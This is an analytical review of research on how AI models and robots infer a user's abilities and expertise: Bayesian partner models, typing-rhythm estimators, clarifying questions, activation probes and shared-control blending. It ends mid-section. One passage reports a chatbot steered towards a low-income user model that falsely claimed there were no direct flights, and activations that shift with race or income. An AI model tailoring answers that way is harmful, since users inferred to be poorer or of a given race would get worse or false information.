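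In the household simulation, the estimates of each partner's abilities were almost entirely correct after five tasks. One simulated partner could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. The other could do everything except put things down in the bedroom and living room. At first, they overruled about 75% of the robot's actions. By the end, this fell below 5% for the less able partner and below 30% for the more able one. Some of the remaining corrections were only about the order of the work. The less able partner may also be easier to predict, since she can carry out fewer plans.

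Tisnikar and colleagues then used a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Here the vector has ten entries, for abilities such as handling tomatoes, chopping and delivering a dish. After five tasks, the robot misjudged 18% to 20% of the simulated partner's abilities. It gave her fewer jobs she couldn't do, but for two of the three kinds of partner it needed correcting about as often as before. Several ways of making a salad are equally good, so the robot can't predict the partner's next step from her abilities alone.

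### Why one ideal plan misjudges people

Real people vary even more than the simulated cooks. Suppose someone who can chop likes to fetch the plates first, but the planner's only plan for a fully able partner starts with chopping. That plan doesn't match what she did, so the robot rejects the correct vector. The plan for a partner who can't chop may happen to match, in which case the robot mistakes her habit for an inability.

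Tisnikar and colleagues' second version, CE-CM-Div, gives each candidate up to 50 plans that pass through different states. The robot keeps the candidate if any plan comes close to the record. The required difference between plans has to be tuned, because plans that are too similar miss how people work, while too strict a requirement discards useful plans.

They compared the versions on 225 recordings from 15 people, who each played 15 rounds of Overcooked with an assistant they could overrule. The interface blocked a different set of actions in each group of five rounds. The first version usually found fewer than ten acceptable candidates per task, so it often had almost nothing to learn from. The second had kept between 120 and 175 after five tasks. The table gives the share of the ten abilities that each version misjudged, and the score for assuming that everyone can do everything.

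| Blocked actions | One plan | Varied plans | Assuming full ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Cutting and delivering | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.20 or 0.40 |
| Handling plates and delivering | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

(The middle row has two values in the last column because a ban on cutting may or may not count as losing the use of the two knives as well.)

Varied plans clearly beat a single plan, but they do barely better than an assistant that has learned nothing about the person. That is much weaker evidence than the household results suggest. The score also gives equal weight to assigning someone a job she can't do and taking away one she can, although these are different harms. The participants had no real impairments, and an interface that blocks them from picking up a tomato doesn't reproduce years of working around a weak grip.

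The matching rule may explain some of the remaining error. A fully able person could do everything a limited person does, so with enough varied plans, a fully able candidate can match almost any record. Avoiding a job is evidence of inability only because able people would sometimes do it. A rule that accepts any plan that fits, however unlikely a person would be to choose it, loses that evidence.

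### Unable or unwilling

The box example can include a third type of person, who can lift the boxes but would rather not. Like the unable person, she takes something light every time, so each turn raises the probability of both types by the same factor. If the two types start out equally likely, they stay equally likely. This is a simple case of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how well they can get it.

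Tisnikar and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the robot is given how much its partner dislikes each job. If she dislikes handling plates more than the robot assumes, it may infer that she can't handle them. They suggest that future work estimate preferences and abilities together.

The robot should carry the boxes whether the person is unable or just reluctant to lift them, so the distinction may not matter at first. It matters if a box is blocking a fire exit while the robot is busy elsewhere, because a reluctant person could still move it herself. Her response would also be evidence about her ability. If a reluctant person would lift the box 80% of the time in such an emergency, then seeing her leave it raises the probability that she is unable from 50% to 83%, while seeing her lift it shows that she is able.

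Lowering the effort can work in a similar way. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) models how observers interpret choices such as two people biting from the same burrito. They might want it badly, have no knife within reach, or be close enough not to mind. Learning that a knife was within reach rules out that explanation and makes the others more likely. A robot could likewise split a heavy box into two lighter ones. If the person still ignores them, weight was probably not the reason.

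A failed attempt is better evidence about ability than avoidance is, because it shows that the person wanted to do the job. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii et al., 2026) separates intent from ability in two economic games. A scripted opponent chose whether to cooperate, which revealed its intent, and its choice then succeeded or failed with a set probability, which revealed its ability. Language-model agents played 50 rounds against this opponent, and some also had to rate its traits and give evidence for their ratings.

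In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can gain by betraying the other, writing ratings raised the agents' accuracy about competence from 0.69 to 0.89 and about cooperativeness from 0.43 to 0.73. (These are F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and misses and have a maximum of 1.) With inconsistent opponents, agents scored 0.06 and 0.02 without ratings, and 0.71 and 0.49 with them. Estimating ability is easier in these games than it is for a household robot, because an opponent has to choose something every round, while a person may never try to lift the box, so the robot never sees them fail.

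The way someone fails can also help an assistant estimate their abilities. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment by Call and colleagues in which a human sometimes failed to give a chimpanzee food. He might tease it with the food or clumsily drop the food, with the movements matched as closely as possible. Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, ran a related test with macaques, using a physical barrier for the "unable" case. According to the reanalysis in their *Correction* (2019), the macaques tried to grab the food more often from an unwilling person and begged more from an unable one. An assistant that records only finished actions would miss such cues, so it would also need to log hesitations, half-completed reaches and deleted formulas.

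The assistant could also ask. Someone who can't lift the boxes and someone who would rather not would both say yes to "Shall I take the boxes?", so the assistant would learn what to do now but not whether the person can lift them. "Could you lift one if you had to?" would distinguish the two, if the person knows the answer and is willing to give it. Watching the person do a different task is less intrusive. Someone who carries her own suitcase upstairs can probably lift a box, while someone who avoids everything heavy, even things she obviously wants, probably can't.

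### Partner models that nobody designed

People can read Tisnikar and colleagues' vector, so a user who saw that the entry for "deliver" was wrong could change it. But a designer has to decide in advance which abilities to list, and each is either present or absent. Some systems use finer scales. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) mentions one that estimates how high a person can reach and how much weight she can lift.

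An agent may also form a model of its partners during training. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make soup with simulated partners who differed in how quickly they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agents were recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. They were rewarded only for the cooking, not for predicting what their partner would do. At any moment, the agent could choose which of the two jobs its partner did.

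Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear probes, simple models that try to predict the partner's speed from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as the agent spent time with its partner. A probe can find information that an agent never uses, but the researchers also tested the agent's behaviour directly. Halfway through an episode, they swapped a partner who was fast at preparing ingredients for one who was fast at serving. Soup production recovered after the swap, and the agent moved most of the new partner's time to serving.

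The agents' models of their partners depended on training. An agent without memory did worse, as did one trained with a single partner. The agent that trained with varied partners but couldn't choose their jobs had the least information about their speeds in its memory, even less than the agent trained with a single partner.

Agents may not need control over the partner's job. In another experiment, the agents could see only their own square of the kitchen, and the partners only prepared ingredients, with varying competence. Agents that had trained with varied partners still made 9.4 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.1 for those without memory. The important condition seems to be that the partner's ability changes what the agent itself should do.

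Mon-Williams and colleagues also found that making the agent faster led it to settle on a policy that ignored differences between partners. All their partners were simulated, and they kept the best of five training runs for each kitchen, so it's unclear how widely this finding applies. But it suggests that an assistant able to do most of a job alone may gain little from learning what its users can do.

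Designers can add the missing pressure by training an agent to predict its partner's actions. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, did this in two simple games where partners might have different goals. The extra training helped more when the agent could observe less about its partner's goal. It may also help with users whose goals are hard to infer, although these partners were simulated too.

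### Whose abilities are hardest to estimate

The assistant has to rely on its prior when it meets a new user. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), the agent picks its first policy at random because it has no history. In the box example, the robot needed three turns to change its plan when 10% of people could not lift the boxes. It would need seven if only 1% could not. Each time a type becomes half as common, the robot needs about one more observation to recognise it, so someone with a rare limitation who uses the assistant only briefly may never get suitable help.

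The standard update can also fail when a person's abilities change. Once she has lifted a single box, the update sets the probability of "unable" to zero, and later evidence can't raise it because each update multiplies the previous probability. If she tires in the afternoon and stops lifting, the robot will keep leaving the boxes for her, however long it watches.

One fix is to assume before each turn that the person may have changed. If the robot allows a 5% chance of a switch each time, it takes over the boxes after she has passed them up three times in a row. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners* uses a rule of this kind, and *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) also allows for change and updates beliefs from a short recent window. Allowing for change causes more false alarms. An able person will happen to choose light things three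 times in a row one time in eight, and the robot will then take over the boxes from her too.

Albrecht and colleagues consider another repair, adding up the probabilities from each turn instead of multiplying them. No single action can then rule a type out, but weak evidence no longer builds up either. With the 90% prior, the robot's belief that the person is unable would rise to 18% after the first turn and stay there, even if she never lifted a box. CE-CM has some of both properties because it pools the candidates it has kept from every task. When Tisnikar and colleagues switched a simulated partner from one set of limits to another after five tasks, the error came back down to about 10%. But they tested one abrupt change between tasks, whereas a person who is tiring or learning changes gradually, often during a task.

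Their method also relies on the partner to overrule the robot whenever its plan conflicts with what she would do. People differ in how readily they correct an assistant, which is part of AI fluency. Someone who lets the robot carry on out of politeness, or because she doesn't know she can stop it, leaves the same record as someone who can't do the job.

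## Estimating a user's expertise from how they write

A household robot can watch its partner do several tasks before relying on an estimate of her abilities, but a chat assistant often has to answer after a single sentence. "Explain priority scheduling" might come from a student who is new to the term, or from an engineer checking a detail of how operating systems decide which program runs next.

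### Clues in a conversation

Vocabulary is the most obvious clue, but a beginner can copy technical terms from lecture notes, and an expert may use plain words to save time. The form of the question can be more informative. Someone who asks what a term means probably knows less than someone who asks how to stop low-priority programs from waiting forever. Spelling is weak evidence, because mistakes can come from haste, dyslexia or writing in a second language. Typing rhythm shows where a writer hesitated, if the interface records it. Follow-up questions show which parts of an answer the user didn't understand, but only after the assistant has chosen a level for that answer.

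Stored history gives an assistant more evidence of a user's expertise, though a chemist's old chats may reveal nothing about her knowledge of accounting. In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers put summaries of past conversations or survey-based profiles into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. They told the model not to speculate further about the user, so they didn't test what happens when an assistant acts on traits it has inferred.

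Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, tested how much a language model can infer about a user's expertise from the query alone. They gave GPT-4o exam questions as if users had typed them, and had it judge each supposed user's expertise five times. Agreement among the five judgements scored 41 on one set of questions and 31 on the other, where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect. The model answered "unknown", arguably the right answer, 28% of the time on the first set and 83% on the second.

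### Explicit and implicit estimates

An assistant estimates a user's expertise explicitly if one part of it outputs a level, such as "Beginner", that another part uses to write the reply. The estimate is implicit if the reply changes with the user's wording but the system never outputs a level. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) defines implicit personalization as a model inferring a user's background from cues in the prompt and tailoring its response to that inference. A model could learn to do this without its designers intending it, from text in which people explain things differently to experts and beginners.

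Researchers can compare an explicit estimate of a user's expertise with the user's actual expertise and count the errors for each group of users. Users who can see the estimate can also correct it. To detect an implicit estimate, researchers have to compare the assistant's replies to differently worded versions of the same request, or examine the model's internal workings.

### Adding typing rhythm to the text

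*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) describes a system that explicitly estimates the user's expertise for every query. It records the text and when each key is pressed and released. For each word, it computes 12 numbers: the average and spread of five timings (how long the user held each key and four intervals between neighbouring keys), plus the typing speed and the number of backspaces. It also keeps these figures for false starts and cursor movements.

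GPT-4.1 then estimates the user's level on a five-point scale from Novice to Expert. Its prompt includes ten of the user's other queries, each with her own rating of her expertise. The model uses her usual level as a baseline. A request for a definition usually lowers the estimate by one level, a question that links concepts leaves it unchanged, and a question about applications or unusual cases can raise it by one. Hesitation or corrections on technical terms can lower the estimate, but fluent typing alone can't raise it.

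A second prompt gives the chatbot this level and describes what users at that level need, such as simple, concrete explanations for novices and dense, precise ones for experts. The prompt also forbids any mention of the level, which kept participants in the study from recognising the adapted replies.

The 40 participants were students of chemistry, computer science or business. Each spent 25 minutes on a task in each subject, and together they wrote 1,270 queries. They rated their own expertise before each query, and these ratings served as the correct answers. The ratings reflect knowledge to some extent. On a nine-question quiz, self-rated novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8 depending on the subject, while people in the top two levels averaged above 7.

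| Method | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|
| In-Dialogue Learning, the best earlier method tested | 1.162 |
| Calling every user a novice | 0.947 |
| Typing rhythm alone, with ten rated examples | 0.790 |
| Text alone, with ten rated examples | 0.488 |
| ExPerT: text and typing rhythm, with ten rated examples | 0.398 |

(The second row follows from the mix of ratings in the study, where 651 of the 1,270 queries came from self-rated novices.)

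ExPerT's error is about a third of the best earlier method's, but that method did worse than labelling every user a novice. Typing rhythm accounts for only about an eighth of the improvement. Most of the rest probably comes from the user's ten self-rated examples, which show the model how that user usually rates their own expertise. When Park and colleagues used other people's examples instead, the estimates got worse, so a first-time user would benefit less. ExPerT also recognised novices much better than experts, with F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.43, and only 45 queries came from self-rated experts.

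Participants gave adapted replies an average satisfaction rating of 4.36 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for ordinary ones. Those adapted replies used the level participants had reported, not one the system had inferred. Sixteen participants later returned to rate new replies to their old queries. They gave 3.98 to replies based on the inferred level, 4.01 to those based on the reported level, and 3.59 to those based on neither. For these users, the inferred level worked about as well as the reported one, though satisfaction doesn't show whether they understood more.

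### Whom typing rhythm misreads

The system can easily misread corrections. One of the paper's sample outputs cites 39 backspaces on the word "accounting" as a sign that the user isn't fluent with the term. But the word has only ten letters, so the user was probably rewriting a longer passage.

Because hesitation can only lower the estimate, people who type with difficulty may be underrated. The examples from the same user help somewhat because they show the model how she normally types. That may be enough for someone who types every word slowly. But technical terms tend to be long, so a person with a tremor is more likely to mistype them. If she mistypes 5% of letters, she will make at least one error in 23% of five-letter words and 56% of 16-letter words such as "crystallographic". A second-language writer may pause over the English spelling of a concept she has used for years, and someone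 who dictates may leave no keystrokes.

Park and colleagues name motor impairments, unfamiliar devices and fatigue as possible sources of error, but they report no results by disability or native language. All participants used a computer in the laboratory. One sample query mixes English with a Korean chemistry term, so some participants were probably writing in a second language, but the overall error rate doesn't show whether the system underrated them.

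### Questions that reveal expertise

Cao and Huang's system, PASSING, asks the user about her expertise. It first drafts an answer to the query and maps the concepts a reader would need to understand it. It then fills in a five-part form based on the Dreyfus model, a 1980 account of how people progress from following rules to acting on intuition. The form covers what the user knows, what kind of information she relies on, how she picks out what matters, whether she reasons step by step or intuitively, and how personally involved she is.

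Before each question, PASSING picks one of 13 strategies for what to ask, such as asking about the difference between two similar concepts or a case where a rule doesn't hold. It then picks one of eight strategies for how to ask it, such as acknowledging that the topic is hard and focusing on one small part. A language model derived these strategies from practice conversations with simulated users, some of whom could refuse to answer. PASSING stops asking when the form is full or it reaches the turn limit.

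In the paper's example, a user asks why telescopes with large apertures can see fainter objects. PASSING asks whether she knows what light-gathering power is and how it differs from magnification. She says she always thought a bigger aperture was mainly about zooming in. PASSING then asks how she would collect more rainwater, and she guesses that a wider opening would help. PASSING classifies her as an Advanced Beginner, the second of five levels. This seems reasonable, but the form also lists her hesitant guess as "intuitive" action, which the Dreyfus model associates with experts.

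In tests with people, PASSING chose the right level 56% to 77% of the time, depending on the language model and the set of questions, and needed 1.2 questions on average. The comparison methods scored between 16% and 20%, but these scores are little evidence of their quality. Every query came from users at all five levels, so a method that learned nothing about the user beyond the query would be right only about one time in five.

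Ten graduate students in computer science and artificial intelligence played all five levels. Their guide described each level in the same terms as PASSING's form, which presumably made the students easier to classify than real beginners and experts. Even simulated experts could be hard to recognise. On the harder set of questions, PASSING with GPT-4o correctly identified all 14 simulated novices but only one of the 14 simulated experts. A couple of short answers may not be enough for an expert to show what she knows.

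### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the assistant misjudges the user's level with probability p if it asks nothing and q if it asks. If a wrong guess costs L and the questions cost c, then asking is worthwhile when

(p − q) × L > c.

In PASSING's tests, the assistant is wrong about 80% of the time without asking (p) and about 30% of the time after asking (q), so asking is worthwhile if a wrong guess is more than twice as bad as having to answer the questions. But few assistants would face equal numbers of users at every level. With the mix of users in the ExPerT study, an assistant that called everyone a novice would be wrong only 49% of the time. If asking still left it wrong 30% of the time, a wrong guess would have to be more than five times as bad as having to answer the questions.

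Asking users questions to estimate their expertise would give everyone except novices a chance of better help. Novices already get the right level by default, but they would have to answer the questions too and would sometimes get the wrong level as a result. Asking only when the first guess is uncertain would reduce this burden, provided the assistant can identify those cases.

How much a wrong guess matters also depends on the task. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) reports that in English conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, underestimating the user's expertise was associated with lower satisfaction, especially on complex tasks. This would favour asking before a complex answer and guessing before a simple one. The evidence is correlational, though, and both expertise and satisfaction were predicted rather than reported by users.

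A simpler option is to let users choose their own level. Participants in the ExPerT study chose one before every query, and replies based on their choices did as well as replies based on the system's estimates. ExPerT itself relied on ten of these self-ratings for each user. Self-rating fails when people misjudge what they know. PASSING's questions might do better in those cases, but Cao and Huang didn't compare them with self-rating.

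### Looking for a user model inside the language model

A chatbot may implicitly estimate a user's expertise even without a separate module for doing so. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such an estimate inside Llama-2-Chat-13B. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. To each conversation they appended a sentence beginning "I think the education of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait. They then trained linear probes to predict the trait from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The probes identified the assigned trait with 94% to 98% accuracy, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that the chatbot has an internal model of its user.

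In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg tested how much of this accuracy the wording could explain. He trained a classifier on the same conversations using only counts of words, word pairs and short runs of letters, without access to a language model's activations.

| Trait | Probe on the model's activations | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
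| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Every probe's score falls within the margin of error of the wording score. The classifier did about as well when it saw only the user's side of the conversation. When Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% for the three traits he could test. Some of the clues were therefore specific to the model that wrote the conversations.

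This undermines the use of accurate probes as evidence that a language model has a user model. The activations carry information about the words in the conversation, and those words were enough to identify the trait, so a probe could score just as well if the language model had drawn no conclusion about the user. But Garg acknowledges that his result doesn't show that the language model lacks a user model. A stronger test would use conversations in which word counts fail to identify the trait. Garg describes a similar case for probes that detect whether a statement is true. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier using only the wording did no better than chance.

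Garg didn't test whether the model uses the information, but Chen and colleagues have separate evidence on this. They shifted the model's activations along the direction associated with a trait and compared the answers. GPT-4 could match the answers to the intended traits at least 93% of the time. In one case, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed there were no direct flights after the researchers shifted its activations towards low socioeconomic status. The reanalysis doesn't affect this result, which shows that the model's answers can depend on such a direction. However, a forced change doesn't prove that the model uses the same direction in ordinary conversations.

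Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that showed users the probes' readings and let them change them. With 19 real users, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Guessing "adult, college-educated, female" for everyone would have done better, with at least 82% right, because all 19 had degrees, at least 17 were adults under 35, and 11 were women. Averaged over all turns, the readings were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

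Later work moved closer to ordinary conversations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes on users' introductions and tracked the probes' predictions over six more rounds of conversation. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on such explicit cues work on natural chats. They treated the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user as correct. The probes' F1 scores fell from about 0.98 on prompts with explicit cues to about 0.4 on natural chats, while probes trained on natural chats scored about 0.7.

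Holmov and colleagues could also change the model's inferences about a user by editing its activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits changed the targeted answer in 78% of tests, compared with 13% for a random edit, but they also changed answers about other traits 37% of the time. A model that can answer a question about a user may not have inferred the answer before being asked.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about expertise. Fuentes and Mueller averaged a model's activations for sentences an expert might write, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and subtracted the average for sentences a novice might write to get a direction for expertise. Shifting the activations of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B towards the expert end raised the reading level of their answers, and shifting them the other way lowered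 it.

Activations also usually lay further towards the expert end when a user mentioned a profession relevant to the question. But in some models they shifted with race or income too, even though these don't determine what someone knows. Income also affected the reading level of the answers, but race mostly did not, so comparing reading levels alone could have missed the shift with race. Fuentes and Mueller had users state their backgrounds outright. Probes trained on explicit cues did badly on natural chats, so the same direction may not respond to the subtler signs of expertise in how a person writes.

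## Choosing the help to fit the estimated user

Once an assistant has some idea of who it is helping, it must decide how to help them. In some systems, the estimate is a number that sets how strongly the machine steers. Others have no identifiable estimate because the agent learned during training to act differently with different people.

### Training with partners of many skill levels

An agent that learns a two-player game by playing with copies of itself (self-play) picks up habits that only its copies share, so it often coordinates badly with anyone else. Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, gets round this without any data from people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, reuse its procedure:

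1. Train several agents by self-play, each from a different random start, so that they settle on different habits.
2. Save a copy of each agent early in training, another midway and another near the end. The early copies stand in for unskilled partners.
3. Freeze all the copies and train a new agent, the cooperator, with partners drawn at random from this pool.

The cooperator learns the policy that earns the highest average score across the pool. If it has a memory, it can raise that average by estimating its partner's skill and adapting to it. It can therefore learn a type-conditioned policy without anyone designing one or including skill in the objective.

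Zhang and colleagues' agent, CECP, seems to have adapted its help to its partner's skill. They trained it in many randomly generated Overcooked kitchens and to predict the kitchen's next state, which depends partly on what the partner does. A simple classifier could then predict the partner's training stage from the agent's memory, more accurately as the episode went on. In one situation, the agent is holding an onion and can reach two pots. It uses the nearer pot when its partner is well trained, but with an early-stage partner it tends to walk to the other pot, where its onion completes a soup.

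In a test with 73 people, CECP earned higher average scores than five earlier methods, and players rated it the most adaptable. People whom the classifier grouped with late-stage partners reported the most experience with the game, though the association was weak. The better the agent predicted a person's moves, the higher the pair scored. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that skilled people are easier to predict, but the agent may coordinate better with people it can predict, whatever their skill.

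Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, choose training partners more deliberately. Their method, GOAT, first trains a generative model on recordings of agents that cooperate, so that it can produce new partners on demand. A second program, the adversary, then searches for partners with whom the cooperator does badly. When the researchers told the adversary to look for the lowest scores, it fixed on useless partners, such as one that stood still in a corner. GOAT therefore looks for the highest regret:

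regret = partner's score with a copy of itself − partner's score with the cooperator.

A partner that scores nothing even with its own copy offers no regret, so the adversary has no reason to pick it.

This keeps hopeless partners out of training, but it can keep beginners out too. The formula uses a copy of the partner as a stand-in for the best possible teammate, and a weak partner's copy is a poor stand-in. Suppose a beginner scores 10 with a copy of herself and 20 with the cooperator, but could score 60 with a better cooperator. She is missing out on 40 points, yet her regret is −10. An expert who scores 100 with a copy of himself and 80 with the cooperator has a regret of 20, so he gets the extra training.

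With 40 human players, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method in the harder of two kitchens and about the same in the other.

*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes an agent with two parts, one that picks from about six modes of play based on what the partner does and one that turns the chosen mode into moves. The modes in such agents tend to end up the same, so training adds a reward for making them differ. In one small kitchen, 24 people averaged 118 points with this agent and 80 with an earlier two-part agent. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a different training reward and reports a test with 19 people. The average human scores in the two papers are identical after rounding, in all five kitchens and for both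 agents, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

None of these four papers breaks down its human scores by the players' skill. Ahmad and colleagues tested their agents separately with early, middle and late simulated partners, but report only the average of the three groups and the spread, not which group did worst. The case that this kind of training helps beginners therefore rests on simulated beginners, and a half-trained network may not behave like a human beginner. The network might wander about the kitchen, while a person who has never played knows that onion soup needs onions but fumbles with the controls.

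### Playing for a weaker partner

Research on chess suggests that this difference matters. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes agents built to play alongside a much weaker partner. This partner, the junior, was Maia, a program that imitates human players of a chosen strength, here around the 20th percentile of an online chess site. The stronger player, the senior, was either one of the new agents or Leela, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human.

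They used two team games. In the stochastic tag team, a fair coin flip before each move determines whether the senior or the junior makes it, and the two can't consult. If the senior sets up a strong attack that needs precise follow-up, the junior may ruin it on the next move. In hand and brain, a chess variant that people also play, the senior names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior chooses a move with it.

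The three new seniors work as follows:

- Tree adds a search through future positions to Maia itself. It explores the moves a weak player would be likely to make and uses no strong engine.
- Expector has a model of the other players. In the tag team, it works out what would happen under each of the four possible results of the next two coin flips, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves its junior would probably make with each type of piece.
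- Attuned is a version of Leela with further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

The table shows each senior's share of wins, counting a draw as half a win, against a team of Leela and Maia. The last column is for ordinary one-on-one chess against Leela.

| Senior | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
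| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

(Another table in the paper puts Expector at 55% and Attuned at 56% in hand and brain. Attuned's last figure is for its tag-team version; the other version managed 4.5%.)

All three beat Leela as teammates but lose badly to it when they play alone. Maia's own results show that being weaker than Leela is not enough to make a good senior. In the tag team, Expector's moves lowered the chance of winning slightly more than Leela's did, by 1.37 percentage points per move against 1.16. But Expector's junior lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's junior lost 4.21.

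Part of that gap arises because Expector also steers the game into positions where the opposing junior is likely to blunder, a tactic with no equivalent for most assistants. Hamade and colleagues tested a version of Expector that only set these traps, which won 62.5%, and a version that only helped its partner, which won 57.0%. The second figure, still above 50%, is the better guide to what an assistant could gain.

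Matching the partner's skill was not enough. The researchers weakened a different engine, Stockfish, until it played about as well as the weak Maia, though it made different mistakes. With Stockfish as the junior, the Expector built for Maia won only 44%.

Individual style also mattered among human-like players. For models of two particular people, an Expector won 57% and 53% when it used a generic model of strong players, and 68% and 66.5% when it used a model of the person in question. An assistant that has correctly placed someone on a five-point scale may therefore still lack much of what it needs to help. However, Hamade and colleagues didn't test their agents with human players, and training a model of one person's chess moves takes a large number of games.

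### Sharing the controls

In shared autonomy the help is continuous, and the assistant has to decide how much of it to give at every moment. *SAPS* (2026) credits Dragan and Srinivasa with formalising the usual approach as policy blending. A common version, which *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* sets out, is a weighted average:

final command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × machine's command.

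The commands can be speeds, forces or positions. At α = 0 the user has full control, and at α = 1 the machine does. A designer can fix α or let it vary with the distance to an obstacle, the force of the user's push, or the machine's confidence in the goal it has inferred. The machine usually helps more when it is more confident.

That last rule can give more help to users who need it less. In the two-goal example, a machine given the user's β assigns 88% probability to her goal after one move if she is skilled and 62% if she isn't. If α rises linearly from 0 at 50% to 1 at 100%, then α is 0.76 for the skilled user and 0.24 for the less skilled one. The skilled user gets about three times as much help because her goal is easier to infer from her moves.

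A weight that changes with the user's performance avoids this problem. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) reports only limited work of this kind. It cites Fdez-Carmona and colleagues, who built a skill profile from how smoothly and directly a person drove a powered wheelchair, and used the profile to trigger assistance. Another personalised wheelchair used a neural network that needed a large amount of new data whenever the driver's skill or surroundings changed.

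In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), Byeon and colleagues trained novices in an urban flying task and adjusted the shared controls according to the Mahalanobis distance between a novice's path and the experts' paths. This distance measures each deviation against how much experts themselves vary. If experts' altitude typically varies by ten metres and their speed by one metre per second, then flying ten metres too high counts the same as flying one metre per second too fast (provided the two vary independently). The obvious rule is to raise α with the distance and lower it as the novice improves. The paper also uses blending to estimate which parts of a task a learner is most ready to learn.

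In simulations, less skilled users gain more from blending. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) used β to set the skill of simulated users of a robotic arm. Users at one skill level took 45% longer to finish the task without blending than with it, while more skilled users took 30% longer. Blending helped at every level tested, but these users chose their moves by the same formula that the machine's model of them used, which real people don't.

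If the user swerves left around a post and the machine swerves right, averaging their commands with equal weights sends them straight into it. Capping α doesn't fix this. *SARI* (2022) capped the robot's confidence at 0.6 so that the person could always steer. But under the formula above, if the two push equally hard in opposite directions, the sum is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the arm still drifts in the robot's direction. The person can override the robot only if it pushes more gently or its confidence falls when she resists.

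People also adapt to the help. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) warns that once users are confident the robot has recognised their task, they may stop moving the joystick and let it do everything. The robot then learns nothing more about how well they steer. A weight that follows performance has a related problem if performance is measured from the blended motion instead of the user's own commands. A novice who drives smoothly because of the machine's help would look like an expert, and the machine would withdraw that help.

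### Matching the level of a written reply

A chat assistant can fit its help to the user by choosing how much knowledge its answers assume. *Speaking the Right Language* examines 25,033 English conversations between users and Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. A language model rated each conversation on a five-point scale for the user's expertise, the expertise of the replies, and the kind of user those replies seemed to address.

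The model rated 64% of users as novices and fewer than 7% as proficient or expert, but the replies were at the proficient or expert level in 77% of conversations. Copilot's replies seemed to be written for someone more skilled than the user in 57% of conversations and for someone less skilled in 4%.

Users did not seem to mind replies above their level. Satisfaction was highest with proficient or expert replies, whatever the user's level. When replies were one level below the user's, average satisfaction turned negative, and it kept falling as the gap grew. The correlation between the gap and satisfaction was −0.29 for complex tasks and only −0.04 for simple ones.

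This result is hard to interpret. The rating may not separate a simple reply from a shallow one, so some of the replies "below the user's level" may have been bad replies. A novice can also be pleased with an impressive answer she hasn't understood. Users wrote more when the replies were close to their own level, perhaps because they understood those replies better, or perhaps because they needed more turns to get what they wanted.

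Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, varied the level of an assistant's replies and measured users' performance. Participants answered two sets of eight certification questions about a business data platform, with ten minutes per set, using an ordinary assistant for one set and an adapted one for the other. The researchers instructed the adapted assistant to give novices plain words, more detail and step-by-step directions, and to give experts short answers with more jargon. They set each person's level from their job and experience, so the assistant didn't have to guess it from the wording of questions.

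The table shows the share of correct answers among questions where people used the assistant.

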